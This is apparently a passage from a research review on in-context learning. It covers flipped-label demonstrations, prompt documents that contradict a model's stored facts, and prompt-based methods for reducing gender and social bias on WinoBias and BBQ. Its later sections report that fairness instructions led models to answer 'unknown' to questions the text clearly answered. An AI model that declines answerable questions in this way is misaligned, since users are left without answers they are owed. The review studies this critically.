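The two log-odds differ by 2P however many demonstrations the prompt contains, but this difference has less effect on the probabilities as R grows. With P = 2.5 and R = 3, the model gives the demonstrated label a probability of 99.6% when labels are normal and 62% when they are flipped. With R = 8, the probabilities are 99.997% and 99.6%. A preference can thus stay in the parameters at full strength while the demonstrations reverse almost every answer. On this reading, the plateau that Kossen and colleagues saw means that further demonstrations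 had stopped adding much to R in those models.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured R and P directly in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Each prompt contained twelve demonstrations of a simple distinction, such as animals versus food or good events versus bad ones. They ran each prompt with normal labels and again with flipped labels, then calculated R as half the sum of the two log-odds and P as half the difference.

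| Qwen3 model | Pull of demonstrations (R) | Pull of word meaning (P) | Log-odds of flipped label (R − P) | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, base | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 | 49% |
| 1.7 billion, base | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 | 53% |
| 4 billion, base | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 | 59% |
| 8 billion, base | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 | 74% |
| 4 billion, instruction-tuned | 7.30 | 6.75 | 0.55 | 63% |

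(The last column converts the average log-odds into a probability, counting only the two labels.)

The demonstrations and the meaning of the words both have stronger effects in larger models, but the effect of the demonstrations grows faster. This supports the claim by Wei and colleagues that larger models follow flipped labels better, although here the change is gradual and a model with only 8 billion parameters already favours the reversed label. Their description of small models as ignoring flipped labels does not fit the smallest Qwen model, which the demonstrations affect about as strongly as the meaning of the words does, so that the two effects cancel out.

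Even the 8-billion-parameter model assigns far lower probability to flipped labels than to normal ones, for which its log-odds are 6.74, a probability of 99.9%. The confidence gap that Kossen and colleagues reported therefore still exists in newer models, at least with twelve demonstrations.

Instruction tuning multiplied both pulls by about 2.5 in the 4-billion-parameter model, so their ratio barely changed. It didn't weaken this model's tendency to follow flipped labels, although it had weakened PaLM's.

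Gao and Gao also traced the competition inside the models by switching off attention heads, the separate attention calculations within each layer, one at a time. Some heads find the demonstrations that resemble the new sentence and copy their labels. Others suppress the usual meaning of the label words, and their combined effect rises from 1.7 on the log-odds scale in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest. Larger models therefore seem to follow flipped labels better partly because they suppress more of the stored preference while processing the prompt.

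### A measure that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks and got a much more pessimistic result. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task, and concludes that demonstrations cannot redefine what a label means in models of this size.

The definition makes any other result impossible:

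override rate = P(answer = true label and answer = reversed label).

When the labels are flipped, the true label and the reversed label always differ, so no answer can match both. A model would therefore score zero whether it followed every flipped label or ignored them all. The same is true of the tasks with three or four labels, because every label moves to a different one. The paper's text, however, describes the rate as correctness under the flipped meanings. That would be the share of answers that match the reversed label, which is well above zero.

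On film reviews with eight demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the reversed label about 52% of the time. For the base version, the paper's accuracy figures imply rates of 22% after one demonstration, 17% after two, 34% after four and 63% after eight. The base model's rate was still rising quickly at eight demonstrations, and Krishna Kumar did not test longer prompts, so we don't know where it would have levelled off.

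The prompts also contained an instruction to classify each review's sentiment as positive or negative. A model that labelled a favourable review "positive" was therefore following the instruction, though contradicting the demonstrations. This conflict makes the test harder for instruction-tuned models in particular, and the instruction-tuned Llama followed the flipped labels less often than its base version.

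These experiments show that eight flipped demonstrations are not enough for a reliable reversal in small models. Gemma 3 4B gave the reversed label on only 18% of film reviews. The experiments don't rule out that such models can learn a reversal, and *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested learned flipped labels to some degree, including two with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. One of its tasks swapped the labels "hate" and "non-hate" for online comments.

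### Training a model to follow its context

How much a model relies on demonstrations depends on its training. In ordinary instruction tuning, a model can often ignore the demonstrations because the instruction and the label words already make the task clear. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) further trained three sizes of Flan-PaLM on 22 datasets, without instructions and with arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar" as labels, so that only the demonstrations showed what each label meant.

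This training included no flipped labels, but it made the models much better at following them. The share of answers that matched the flipped label rose by 26.5 percentage points in the smallest model and by 34 in the largest. Because the models had started far below chance, these gains brought them only to around chance on average, though they did clearly better than chance on some of the test collections. The training also lowered the smallest model's accuracy on tasks with ordinary labels by six to seven percentage points.

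After symbol tuning, the models still had only a partial ability to override a preference, so a user could not depend on prompting to correct one. However, a few thousand steps of extra training improved that ability a lot, which is evidence against the idea that a fixed limit on in-context learning caused the earlier failures. A developer who can retrain the model could also train it on the reversed task itself. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that a model performed very poorly on a reversed yes/no task when given only demonstrations, and did much better after fine-tuning, especially when the prompt also contained demonstrations.

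### Documents that contradict what a model remembers

A search of the research literature found no flipped-label test of a 2026 flagship model. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a document in the prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a film, and placed a document containing a false answer before each one. In a second version, the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. A third version used 100 of the questions and added a warning that the document might contain errors, with an instruction to the model to rely on its own knowledge.

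| Model | False sentence alone | After the model has given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

(Each figure is the share of questions on which the model repeated the false answer.)

A single false sentence changed almost every answer. Some of these changes are unsurprising, because the models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without the sentence and so often had little knowledge to override. But when the prompt restated GPT-5.5's earlier answer, the model still switched to the false one on 98% of the questions it had got right. Stored knowledge made more difference when the model's own answer was part of the conversation. GPT-5.5 then changed its answer on 95%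 of the questions about obscure subjects and 71% of those about well-known ones.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models on psychology, economics and health questions that all of them could reliably answer. Each question came with a document that argued for a plausible wrong answer. The models usually adopted the wrong answer, and only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict. When a response did mention one, the model was much more likely to keep the right answer. By contrast, the models mostly rejected the openly absurd claims in FaithEval, an older collection of documents.

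Plausibility also made a large difference in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), which tested GPT-5.2 among other models. When told to answer only from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 72% with an implausible contradiction and 34% with a plausible one. When told to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its knowledge. Under both instructions, the source it was supposed to ignore still affected its answers.

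These results strongly suggest that current models don't rigidly stick to what they learned in training, at least about facts. Habits may be harder to override. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested leading models on instructions that conflict with the conventions of post-training, and reports that the models often kept doing what they had been trained to do, which it calls "cognitive inertia".

### From labels and facts to opinions

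A document about who directed a film gives the model a reason to change its answer, but no document can settle how high taxes should be. The near-total success of false documents in changing factual answers is therefore not evidence of how easily a prompt could shift a model's political lean.

Flipped labels are closer to the case of bias, since they show a different pattern of answers without giving a reason for it. But a model can learn to use the labels as a code, writing "negative" for reviews it still processes as favourable. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found something similar inside small base models that had to say whether a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" fitted a dog or a cat. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", the models identified at most 12% of the dogs, and the accuracy of Qwen3 8B fell from 86% to zero. Liu then read off which answer Llama 3.2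 1B favoured at each layer. Halfway through, this was almost always "dog", but the later layers replaced it with "cat". This is a case of offsetting, because the demonstrations changed the output but left the recognition of dogs intact.

The same experiment suggests a problem with using examples to correct a political lean. Suppose a model leans left, and a developer adds eight right-wing answers to the prompt, all of which are "no". If the model then answers "no" to a new question, it may only be copying the word. The developer can check by choosing questions so that the right-wing answer is "yes" for half of them. Examples that contradict a gender stereotype need a similar check.

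The preferences may also differ in strength. A model's training data contains a great many texts that link praise with the word "positive", and very few that contradict this. The data contains arguments on both sides of rent control, so a political lean could be much easier to shift than the meaning of a label, or harder if post-training has reinforced it. Label tests can't show which is true, because they measure a different preference.

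Most importantly, people who want to correct a bias usually want a neutral answer, whereas flipped labels push the model as hard as possible towards the opposite one. An even split can also be misleading. Flipped labels brought the smallest Qwen model in Gao and Gao's table to almost exactly 50–50, but only because the demonstrations and the meaning of the words happened to influence it equally in opposite directions. A similar balance on one political question would probably not hold on another where the model's lean is stronger or weaker.

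## Do balanced examples remove gender and other social biases?

Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple tried to correct gender stereotypes in language models by filling the prompt with either balanced examples or examples that contradicted the stereotypes. At best, the examples cut one model's average gender bias by almost half, but the model still linked largely the same occupations with each gender as it did without the examples.

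### Measuring bias with pronouns

The experiments use WinoBias, a set of 3,160 English sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. It covers 40 occupations, 20 mostly female and 20 mostly male in 2017 US employment statistics. Half of the sentences are ambiguous. The researchers give their own example, "The flutist asked the drummer if she liked the composition", and ask who "she" is. Grammatically, it could be either musician. The other half are unambiguous, like "The flutist met the drummer and gave her the score", where "her" can only be the drummer.

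For each occupation, the bias is the difference between two rates:

bias = P(model picks the occupation | male pronoun) − P(model picks the occupation | female pronoun).

Suppose a model picks the carpenter in 70% of the carpenter sentences with a male pronoun and in 20% of those with a female one. Its bias for carpenters is +50 percentage points. A bias of −50 for nurses would mean an equally strong association with women. To get a single figure for a model, the researchers average the absolute values over all 40 occupations, so that opposite stereotypes don't cancel out. A model that picked occupations at random would score close to zero too, so they also report accuracy on the unambiguous sentences.

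They measured this bias in two formats. In the first, the words "The pronoun 'she' refers to the" follow the sentence, and the model continues the text. They call the result the intrinsic bias. In the second, the model answers a multiple-choice question whose options are the two occupations and "Unknown". Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 36.87% in the first format and 27.79% in the second. In the second format, the bias was 7.30% for unambiguous sentences, where the model mostly followed the grammar. The stereotype had the most influence in ambiguous sentences, which give no reason to choose either person, and the bias there was 48.69%.

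The correlation between the 40 biases in one format and the 40 in the other was at least 0.94 in all four models tested: the tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B (all now old). The researchers present this as support for the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that social biases absorbed in pretraining reappear when someone adapts a model to a task. Steed and colleagues, who coined the term in 2022, found little support for the idea, as did most others who tested it. But those studies used fine-tuning, mainly on older models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, and they often used different tests of bias before and after fine-tuning.

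Using the same measure both times makes the comparison cleaner, but it also makes a high correlation easier to get. The "intrinsic" test is itself a prompt, and it uses the same question about the same sentences. A harder test of the hypothesis would have compared the multiple-choice answers with, say, the pronouns in stories the model writes about carpenters and nurses.

Sivakumar and colleagues also stress that they claim no causal link, although the word "transfer" suggests one. The closest they came to testing for one was a small experiment on Mistral 7B, in which they replaced the outputs of its most biased attention heads with average values. Intrinsic bias fell from 34% to 27% when they did this to ten heads, but only to 31% when they did it to twenty. Those heads evidently contribute to the bias, but most of it remained after the replacement.

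### What a correlation leaves out

It is easy to misread "bias transfers" as "prompting doesn't reduce bias". As with the political stances discussed earlier, the correlation reflects only the pattern of the biases, not their size. Suppose a model's biases for four occupations are +60, +20, −20 and −60, and a prompt cuts each of them in half. Both sets average zero, so the formula is short:

ρ = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²) = 4,000 / √(8,000 × 2,000) = 1.0,

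where x is an occupation's bias before the prompt and y its bias afterwards.

| Biases after the prompt | Average size | Correlation with the original biases |
|---|---|---|
| +60, +20, −20, −60 (no change) | 40 | 1.0 |
| +30, +10, −10, −30 | 20 | 1.0 |
| +3, +1, −1, −3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| +20, +60, −60, −20 | 40 | 0.6 |
| −60, −20, +20, +60 | 40 | −1.0 |

Judged by correlation, a prompt that removes 95% of the bias does no better than one that removes none, and a prompt that only swaps stereotypes between occupations, as in the fourth row, looks like an improvement. Correlation can also stay high in real models when bias falls. Llama 3 70B's average bias fell by more than half, from 21.96% in the text-continuation format to 9.88% in the multiple-choice format, but the correlation was still 0.94.

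The slope of a line through the points would be a better measure of how large the remaining biases are. In this example it equals Σxy/Σx², which is 0.5 when the prompt halves the biases and 0.05 in the third row. The correlation is still useful, because if it stays high, the remaining errors disadvantage the same people as before, such as women in construction and men in nursing, and the prompt has weakened the stereotypes without replacing them.

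### Up to 100 examples

In the main experiment with demonstrations, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B between 20 and 100 solved pronoun questions before each new one. Some prompts contained only answers that fit the stereotype, and some only answers that contradict it. The balanced prompts contained roughly equal numbers of both, plus about as many ambiguous sentences with the answer "Unknown". The table shows some results from the published version by Sivakumar and colleagues.

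| Examples in the prompt | Average bias | Accuracy on unambiguous sentences | Correlation with intrinsic bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.79% | 94.93% | 0.98 |
| 20 balanced | 26.28% | 96.73% | 0.97 |
| 20 counter-stereotypical | 24.30% | 97.43% | 0.97 |
| 100 balanced | 18.25% | 83.12% | 0.91 |
| 100 counter-stereotypical | 20.55% | 90.51% | 0.92 |
| 100 stereotypical | 30.64% | 96.93% | 0.97 |
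| 100 counter-stereotypical, with the most biased occupations oversampled | 15.13% | 88.73% | 0.91 |

A hundred balanced examples removed about a third of the bias, and the best set removed 46%. The correlation never fell below 0.90 for any number or type of example. By the standard of equal treatment, the examples helped but left the model clearly biased.

With 100 balanced examples, the model's error rate on unambiguous sentences also rose from 5% to 17%. A likely reason is that about a third of the examples have the answer "Unknown", which may have led the model to give that answer too often. This would reduce its bias on ambiguous sentences, where "Unknown" is a sensible reply, but also its accuracy on unambiguous ones, where "Unknown" is wrong.

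The number of examples affects bias, but bias doesn't fall steadily as examples are added. An earlier version of this work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), used at most 30 examples. Bias barely changed, from 25.74% with three balanced examples to 25.28% with 30. In the later experiment, bias with balanced examples fell to 20.58% at 40 examples, rose slightly at 60 and 80, and fell again at 100. These results don't show what effect 500 examples would have.

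Oversampling gave the lowest bias. The researchers chose occupations for the examples in proportion to how biased the model was about them, so a strongly stereotyped job like carpenter appeared more often. The same prompt often reversed the bias on unambiguous sentences, even for carpenters and construction workers, but only weakened it on ambiguous ones.

This may also make the 15.13% figure look better than it should. If an occupation has a bias of +30 on ambiguous sentences and −10 on unambiguous ones, pooling the two gives +10, although the average distance from zero is 20. Some of the overall figures suggest that the researchers pooled the two kinds of sentence before taking absolute values.

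A hundred counter-stereotypical examples about occupations that do not appear in WinoBias lowered the bias to 16.77%, compared with 20.55% when the examples used WinoBias occupations. This is the most encouraging result for prompting, because the model cannot simply have been copying answers about particular jobs and must have picked up something more general. But the test questions were still pronoun puzzles in the same format, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a prompt would also reduce stereotypes in the job references or bedtime stories the model writes.

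### Base models and other kinds of bias

Occupational stereotypes seem to come mainly from pretraining. Sivakumar and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered intrinsic bias from 40.87% to 34.06% in Mistral 7B and from 30.93% to 29.46% in Falcon 40B, with correlations between the base and tuned versions of 0.99 and 0.98. The pattern was different for political leanings in a comparison by Aldahoul and colleagues, where post-training moved a newer Falcon model about three points to the left.

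A tuned model could be more biased than its base version when the prompt included examples. With three examples, tuned Mistral had an average bias of 29.15%, compared with 23.48% for base Mistral. But base Mistral was much less accurate (74% against 93%), and a model that makes more random mistakes looks less biased on this measure.

To study other groups, the researchers used BBQ-lite, a set of questions about short scenes. In one, a well-dressed friend and a casually dressed friend come to a party, the well-dressed one plays loud music all night, and the model must say who was a rude guest. A group's score is the share of answers naming that group that were given to unflattering questions, and 0.5 means no bias. If a model names the older person 100 times and 60 of those answers are to unflattering questions, the score is 0.6.

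For Llama 3 8B, the correlation between intrinsic scores and scores on multiple-choice questions was 0.99 for socio-economic status, 0.98 for age, 0.81 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. With three examples, the correlation rose to 0.82 for religion, 0.69 for sexual orientation and 0.66 for nationality, so adding examples made the pattern of multiple-choice scores in these categories more like the intrinsic one.

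These numbers are hard to compare. The age category has only two groups, old and not old, so a correlation near 1 means little more than that the same group fared worse both times. The nationality category has many groups, so their order can change in far more ways. The low correlation for nationality also doesn't show that prompting reduced that bias, because the results for these groups include only correlations and accuracy, not the size of the bias.

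### Prompts designed to remove the bias

The same researchers also tested several prompt-based debiasing methods. Some add one sentence to the prompt, and others make the model answer in several steps. The table shows the results for the two Llama models.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: average bias | Llama 3 8B: correlation | Llama 3 70B: average bias | Llama 3 70B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.79% | 0.98 | 9.88% | 0.94 |
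| Short fairness instruction | 25.83% | 0.96 | 11.81% | 0.94 |
| Model first explains possible stereotypes | 29.03% | 0.97 | 9.04% | 0.92 |
| Model answers, then revises | 29.59% | 0.97 | 10.62% | 0.95 |
| Assigned role, then self-reflection | 28.62% | 0.96 | 9.85% | 0.92 |
| Causality-based method | 5.67% | 0.69 | 5.98% | 0.88 |
| Reversed stereotype, "all" | 18.05% | −0.62 | 28.96% | −0.80 |
| Reversed stereotype, "most" | 9.33% | −0.47 | 18.12% | −0.74 |

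The first four methods made little difference, and three of them made the smaller model slightly more biased. Having Llama 3 8B reason step by step did not help either. Sivakumar and colleagues describe this as reducing bias, but their own figures show 34.41% with reasoning against 27.79% without it. Instructions in the other direction were not much more powerful. When Mackraz and colleagues told the model to pick the option that "embraces misogyny and gender bias", its bias rose only to 32.79%, with a correlation of 0.97. (The next section covers other tests of fairness instructions.)

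The causality-based method prompts the model with the question twice, first with neutral placeholders instead of the original terms, so that the model has to work from the facts of the sentence, and then with the original words. It removed 80% of Llama 3 8B's bias but lowered its accuracy by about five points. On the other three models, the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95, which the researchers count as a failure to stop bias transfer.

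The method did considerably better when judged by how much it reduced bias. It cut Llama 3 70B's bias from 9.88% to 5.98% and Falcon's from 28.23% to 17.98%, both reductions of more than a third, although Falcon's accuracy also fell from 93% to 77%. Mistral's bias was 16.39% after debiasing, but its starting point is uncertain because its published results without debiasing are identical to Llama 3 8B's in every column, which looks like a copying error. A user who cares how often the model stereotypes people would call these results partial successes.

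The last two methods precede the question with a false generalisation that contradicts the stereotype about each occupation, such as "All flutists are men, and all drummers are women". As a control, the researchers used irrelevant sentences such as "all people are alive", which left the bias at about 29%. The reversed stereotypes had a much stronger effect. Llama 3 8B became less biased overall, but most of the remaining bias was against the stereotypes. The model correctly resolved 95% of the counter-stereotypical sentences but only 80% of the stereotypical ones.

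This approach can overcorrect. Llama 3 70B started with little bias, but the sentence about "all" flutists and drummers reversed the bias (a correlation of −0.80) and nearly tripled its average size, to 28.96%. Falcon kept the usual pattern, with a correlation of 0.87, so the same wording was too weak for Falcon and too strong for Llama. The approach also works only if someone knows the stereotype about every occupation in advance.

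Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning skills respond better to debiasing prompts. The evidence is weak because they tested only four models, and the one that scored highest on their reasoning test, Llama 3 70B, kept a higher correlation under the causality-based method than Llama 3 8B did. The methods were also unreliable for other groups. On questions about sexual orientation, assigning Llama 3 8B a role and asking it to reflect reduced its accuracy from 92% to 54%.

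### Choosing the examples more carefully

Other researchers have looked for ways to select a few good examples instead of adding more. In *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) build on the finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model may favour one label even when the text to be judged is just "N/A". They score a prompt by the entropy of the model's answer to such a blank input, so a prompt scores higher when the model spreads probability more evenly across the labels.

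Trying every possible prompt takes a lot of computation, because eight candidate examples can form 109,600 prompts, counting every subset and order. The researchers therefore add one example at a time, choosing the one that makes the prediction on the blank input most even, and stop when no addition improves it. With eight candidates, this takes at most 36 checks. On a task that sorts questions into six types, this method raised the accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, from 47.9% to 66.8%. On film reviews, its accuracy was 91.2%, slightly below the average prompt's 92.7%.

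As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, "fair" in this method means even-handed between labels, not between social groups. Removing a model's preference for one label does not correct differences in how it treats those groups. A model that screens loan applications could favor neither "approve" nor "reject" on a blank form and still approve 70% of men and 30% of women.

Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025), in *SMITE*, include social fairness directly. Their method picks examples that minimise

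E = α·π + (1 − α)·ψ,

where π is the share of wrong predictions, ψ is the gap between two groups in the share of favourable predictions, and α sets how much accuracy counts. With α at 0.5, a prompt that gets 20% of cases wrong and has a gap of 10 percentage points scores 0.15.

The researchers can't calculate this error on the new cases because the right answers are unknown, so for each new person they find the most similar person of the same sex in the labelled data and test candidate prompts on these stand-ins. They begin with one example per new case and keep adding more for whichever case has the highest error. Chhikara and colleagues report that this improved both accuracy and fairness in four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. But they choose examples for a whole batch of people at once, so the prediction about one applicant could depend on who else is in the batch.

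The method also needs a large collection of labelled cases, almost 44,000 for one of its two datasets, and someone with that much data has alternatives to prompting. *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) raises this problem for the whole approach, since people usually rely on a few examples because they have no large labelled set. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025) examines simpler selection rules for medical images (random, similarity-based and cluster-based) and finds limitations in all of them.

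Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, testing eight example-based methods, mainly on GPT-4o mini. The model had to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a defendant will reoffend, or whether a customer will default on a payment. Each prompt contained 16 examples. In the balanced prompts, half the examples came from the disadvantaged group and half had the favourable outcome. The table shows the gap between groups in the share of favourable predictions, the same quantity as ψ.

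| Prediction and groups compared | No examples | 16 random examples | 16 balanced examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.156 |
| Income, by race | 0.213 | 0.124 | 0.151 |
| Reoffending, by sex | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.015 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.608 | 0.393 | 0.551 |
| Default, by sex | 0.087 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Default, by age | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.067 |

Adding examples, whether balanced or random, narrowed the gap in five of the six comparisons, but balanced examples did better than random ones in only two. Including some real cases seems to help more than balancing them. More elaborate ways of selecting examples had unpredictable results. In the comparison of reoffending by race, one version of a method that searches for the best set of examples reduced the gap to 0.155, while another left it at 0.609.

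Results for newer models were also mixed. On income by race, balanced examples slightly widened GPT-5's overall gap, from 0.163 to 0.174, but roughly halved the gap among people who actually earned more than $50,000, from 0.219 to 0.107.

Li and colleagues also explain why such methods looked more promising in earlier studies. Those studies usually tested models on artificially balanced data, with equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable outcomes. When the researchers tested on the natural mix instead, the average gap in favourable predictions between groups more than doubled.

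Part of that increase is arithmetic. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 80% of high earners and 20% of everyone else, whatever their sex. In a balanced test, half of the men and half of the women are high earners, so the model predicts a high income for 50% of each group and the gap is zero. If in reality 30% of the men and 10% of the women are high earners, the model predicts a high income for 38% of the men and 26% of the women, a gap of 12 points, even though it treats men and women with the same income the same way.

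The other two measures avoid this problem because they compare people whose actual outcomes are the same. For income by sex, they hardly changed between the two kinds of test data. They rose for income by race, but a random sample of 512 people may include few high earners from the minority group, so some of the rise could be due to chance. The warning about balanced test data is sound, but it applies most strongly to the simplest measure of fairness.

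### A bias that examples did undo

Examples can undo some learned biases with much less effort. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, gave Llama 3 8B a non-social bias by fine-tuning it on 200 examples in which one answer always went with short texts and the other with long ones. One task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, which should not depend on their length. After fine-tuning, the model was better at recognising each answer when the text had the length paired with that answer in the examples.

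They then put 16 randomly chosen examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters again, and this counteracted the bias. When they instead used examples with the opposite link between length and answer, the model picked up the opposite bias, much as Llama 3 70B did when given reversed stereotypes.

The most plausible reason 16 examples achieved more here than 100 did for gender is that the preference was much weaker. It came from 200 examples and a brief round of fine-tuning, while stereotypes about nurses and carpenters come from an enormous amount of text. In the log-odds account, a weaker stored preference takes less evidence to cancel. Schoch and Ji suggest another possible reason: the model may already have known the task from pretraining, so the examples only had to bring that knowledge back. Gender stereotypes, by contrast, come mainly from pretraining.

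In their other experiments, models began to pick up a length bias from about eight examples, and the effect usually grew as the prompt got longer. On one dataset, the bias appeared even when the texts for the two answers differed by only about three words on average. A handwritten set of 100 examples perfectly balanced between men and women could therefore still teach the model a new bias if, for instance, the sentences about women are slightly longer and more often have the same answer.

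## When do instructions to be fair work, and when do they fail?

An instruction takes less work to write than a set of examples, and it can name the bias to avoid. Fairness instructions achieved little in the pronoun tests by Sivakumar and colleagues. They appear to work much better on a popular benchmark that lets the model answer "can't be determined", though part of that success comes from models declining to answer.

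### Asking a model to correct itself

In *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Aponte and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that require only a second message. In the explanation method, the first message shows the model a multiple-choice question and asks which answers rely on invalid assumptions, and the second asks the model to answer the question. In the reprompting method, the model answers first, and the second message tells it to remove bias from its answer and try again.

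Their questions came from BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which has 58,492 questions about stereotypes. In one, a tutor has an African American student and a Caucasian student, one of whom is going for an A while the other just wants to pass. The question is who is hoping for an A, and the options are the two students and "Can't be determined". The last is correct because the text doesn't identify the student. Picking the Caucasian student follows a stereotype about academic ability. Other BBQ questions are unambiguous, as this one would be if the text named the student who wanted the A.

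BBQ's bias score for ambiguous questions is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2s/m − 1),

where m is the number of answers that name a person or group and s is the number of those that follow the stereotype. Every answer that names someone is wrong here, so the formula reduces to the share of stereotyped answers minus the share that go against the stereotype. The last two columns of the table use this to work out both shares for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered 15,556 ambiguous questions.

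| Method | Bias score | Accuracy | Stereotyped answers | Answers against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.136 | 69.8% | 21.9% | 8.3% |
| Explanation | 0.045 | 83.8% | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| Reprompting | 0.023 | 82.1% | 10.1% | 7.8% |

Both methods cut stereotyped answers by about half. Reprompting gets the lower score mostly because it leaves more answers that go against the stereotype, and these cancel out stereotyped answers in the score.

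Gallegos and colleagues used only ambiguous questions in this test. A model that answered "can't be determined" to every question would get a perfect score, so a high score could mean that a model is fairer or only that it is more evasive.

### Choosing the instruction to fit the question

Bae, Choi and Lee (2025), in *DeCAP*, tested both ambiguous and unambiguous questions and found that an instruction to be fair made the model much less accurate on the unambiguous ones. Without any instruction, the tuned Llama 3 8B answered 31.7% of ambiguous questions and 84.6% of unambiguous ones correctly. When told to treat all groups equally and to choose "unknown" when it lacked information, it answered 84.6% of ambiguous questions correctly, but only 57.2% of unambiguous ones. With the explanation method, accuracy was 55.3% on ambiguous questions and 54.0% on unambiguous ones.

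Their own method, DeCAP, first estimates whether a question is ambiguous. A Llama model answers the question and gives a reason, and a program measures how much this reply overlaps with the text. If the text contains the answer, the reply will probably repeat parts of it, so DeCAP treats high overlap as a sign that the question is unambiguous. If the question seems ambiguous, DeCAP adds an instruction to choose "unknown" instead of making assumptions. Otherwise, it adds an instruction to choose the right answer from the information given. Finally, DeCAP looks up similar questions in a collection of sensitive questions with acceptable replies. A model uses these as examples to write a neutral sentence about the case, which DeCAP also adds to the prompt.

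The overlap test correctly classified about 88% of ambiguous questions and about 88% of unambiguous ones. Asking Llama 3 directly whether a question was ambiguous worked much worse, because the model recognised only 34% of the unambiguous ones.

On an even mix of the two kinds, DeCAP raised average accuracy across eight small models from 46.9% to 69.8%, while the fixed instruction reached 58.0%. DeCAP also lowered the average bias score from 9.7% to 2.1%. Without the neutral sentence, accuracy was still 69.1% but bias was 4.3%, so picking the right instruction produced nearly all of the accuracy gain, and the neutral sentence roughly halved the remaining bias.

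DeCAP benefits from BBQ questions coming in two distinct kinds, but many real decisions don't fit neatly into either. A resume contains relevant information but rarely settles whether to interview someone, and an employer who needs a decision can't use "unknown" as an answer.

### Can models tell what is biased?

An instruction to avoid bias relies on the model's ability to recognise it. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, tested this ability by showing models BBQ questions with answers and asking whether the answers were biased. Llama 2 7B Chat identified biased answers well, but it also labelled over 90% of the unbiased ones as biased. Its high detection rate therefore does not show that it can tell the two apart, because a model that labels almost everything as biased will catch almost every biased answer. The researchers suspect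 that models react to words associated with bias, regardless of what the text says about the people involved.

A model like this may respond to a fairness instruction by avoiding the whole subject. Yang and colleagues tried three kinds of debiasing prompt: reprompting, adding a short phrase meant to bring up what the model knows about bias, and asking the model to reason step by step about avoiding bias. The table shows their results for two of the models.

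| Model and prompt | Ambiguous questions: correct | Unambiguous questions: correct | Unambiguous questions: "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, none | 35.9% | 77.3% | 13.4% |
| Mistral 7B, reprompting | 42.0% | 67.7% | 18.0% |
| Mistral 7B, added phrase | 90.0% | 17.1% | 77.1% |
| Mistral 7B, reasoning | 85.3% | 37.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, none | 78.6% | 89.1% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reprompting | 87.4% | 64.7% | 30.9% |
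| GPT-3.5 Turbo, added phrase | 93.2% | 52.7% | 44.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning | 98.0% | 71.5% | 26.8% |

Reprompting GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the combinations that had looked very successful on ambiguous questions alone, gained 9 points on those questions here but lost 24 on the unambiguous ones. With the added phrase, Mistral answered "unknown" to three-quarters of the questions whose answer was in the text.

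The usual bias score doesn't show this because, on unambiguous questions, it leaves out "unknown" answers. If a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 such questions and splits the other 20 evenly between the stereotyped and the opposite choice, its bias score is zero, even though it failed to answer most of the questions.

Avoiding an answer can also be unfair. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) gives the example of a man and a woman at an engineering event. If the text says that the woman is the engineer, answering "unknown" is wrong and ignores a fact that contradicts the stereotype.

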